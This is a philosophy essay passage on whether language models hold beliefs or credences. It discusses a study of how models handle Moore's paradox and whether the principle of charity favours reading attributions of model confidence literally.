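"It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, but it is absurd to say. The philosopher G. E. Moore explained that people who assert something imply that they believe it, so the second half of the sentence seems to take back what the speaker implied in the first. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models understand this in *Assertion and Belief*.

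They gave 12 models, including Claude Haiku 5.5, sentences of this form built from 200 propositions and spoken by a character named Robin, and asked whether what she said made sense. Overall, the models accepted these sentences less often than ordinary ones but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. Paraphrasing the sentences generally made little difference. When Robin was only reading the first half aloud from a worksheet, not asserting it, and then added that she didn't believe it, acceptance rose by 53 percentage points with reasoning turned on and 40 without.

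A second experiment suggests that the models weren't basing their answers on what Robin believed. Suppose Robin has seen inspection results showing that a glass skywalk is safe, but she can't bring herself to believe it. Most of the models predicted that she would say it isn't safe, rather than "It is safe, but I don't believe it is." Yet when told that she had said the second sentence, many answered that she might well be in that situation. With reasoning on, each family of models accepted between 27% and 58% of the situations in which it also predicted that Robin wouldn't say the sentence. The Qwen models and Claude Haiku also mentioned Moore by name in more than 89% of their reasoning texts. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models have learned the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

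This result weakens any argument that models have beliefs because they talk sensibly about belief. A model can correctly identify when "I don't believe it" makes sense by reproducing philosophy from its training data, so its sensible use of "I believe" is poor evidence that it believes anything. The result doesn't show that models have no beliefs, since the questions were about Robin's beliefs, and a two-year-old can believe that it is raining without understanding what assertion requires.

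### Does charity favour a non-literal reading?

If attributions are probably false when read literally, that might seem a reason to read them another way, by what philosophers call the principle of charity. Donald Davidson argued that we can't interpret a stranger's language at all unless we assume that most of her beliefs are true. Charity seems to favour reading claims about models' confidence as shorthand or operational definitions, because many of the claims would then be true even if no model has a credence.

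But charity doesn't apply equally to every subject. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that we should start by assuming the stranger is right about whether it is raining or whether there are chairs in the room, but not about monetary policy or quantum computing. Whether language models have credences is much more like the questions about monetary policy or quantum computing, which experts often get wrong. Herrmann and Levinstein also mention the philosopher David Lewis's version of the principle, which says we should even attribute mistakes to people if we would have made the same ones with their evidence and training. Given how well models answer questions, a researcher who thinks they have degrees of confidence is making at worst an understandable mistake.

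Scientists have often been sincerely wrong. In 1859 the astronomer Urbain Le Verrier proposed that an unseen planet, later called Vulcan, was disturbing Mercury's orbit. Several observers reported seeing it, but no such planet exists. We could make some of these astronomers' claims true by reading "Vulcan" as shorthand for the irregularity in Mercury's orbit, but then it would be hard to explain why they looked for it with telescopes. It would also be hard to explain why Kumaran and colleagues searched for confidence inside a network if they were using the word as shorthand.

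Charity is a stronger reason to read a sentence non-literally when the researcher who wrote it already thinks that models have no credences, because a literal reading would then make her insincere as well as mistaken. This reason depends on what she believed when she wrote the sentence, not on whether it is true. Fierro and colleagues found computer scientists divided over whether models know things, so the charitable reading of the same words might differ between papers.

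If a theory of belief implies that these attributions are false when read literally, we might change the theory instead of our reading of the sentences. Grzankowski and colleagues think the fact that so many people readily say models believe things is some evidence about what "belief" means. A theory on which all these people are wrong needs to explain their mistake. Science can correct ordinary usage, as it did when biologists decided that kelp isn't a plant, but a definition of "plant" that excluded half the plants in a garden would be a bad one.

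This charitable literal reading could make many of the attributions true, but it helps less with the numerical ones. Even if a modest account of credence makes it true that a model is fairly confident that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, that leaves open whether its credence is 0.55, 0.65 or 0.76.
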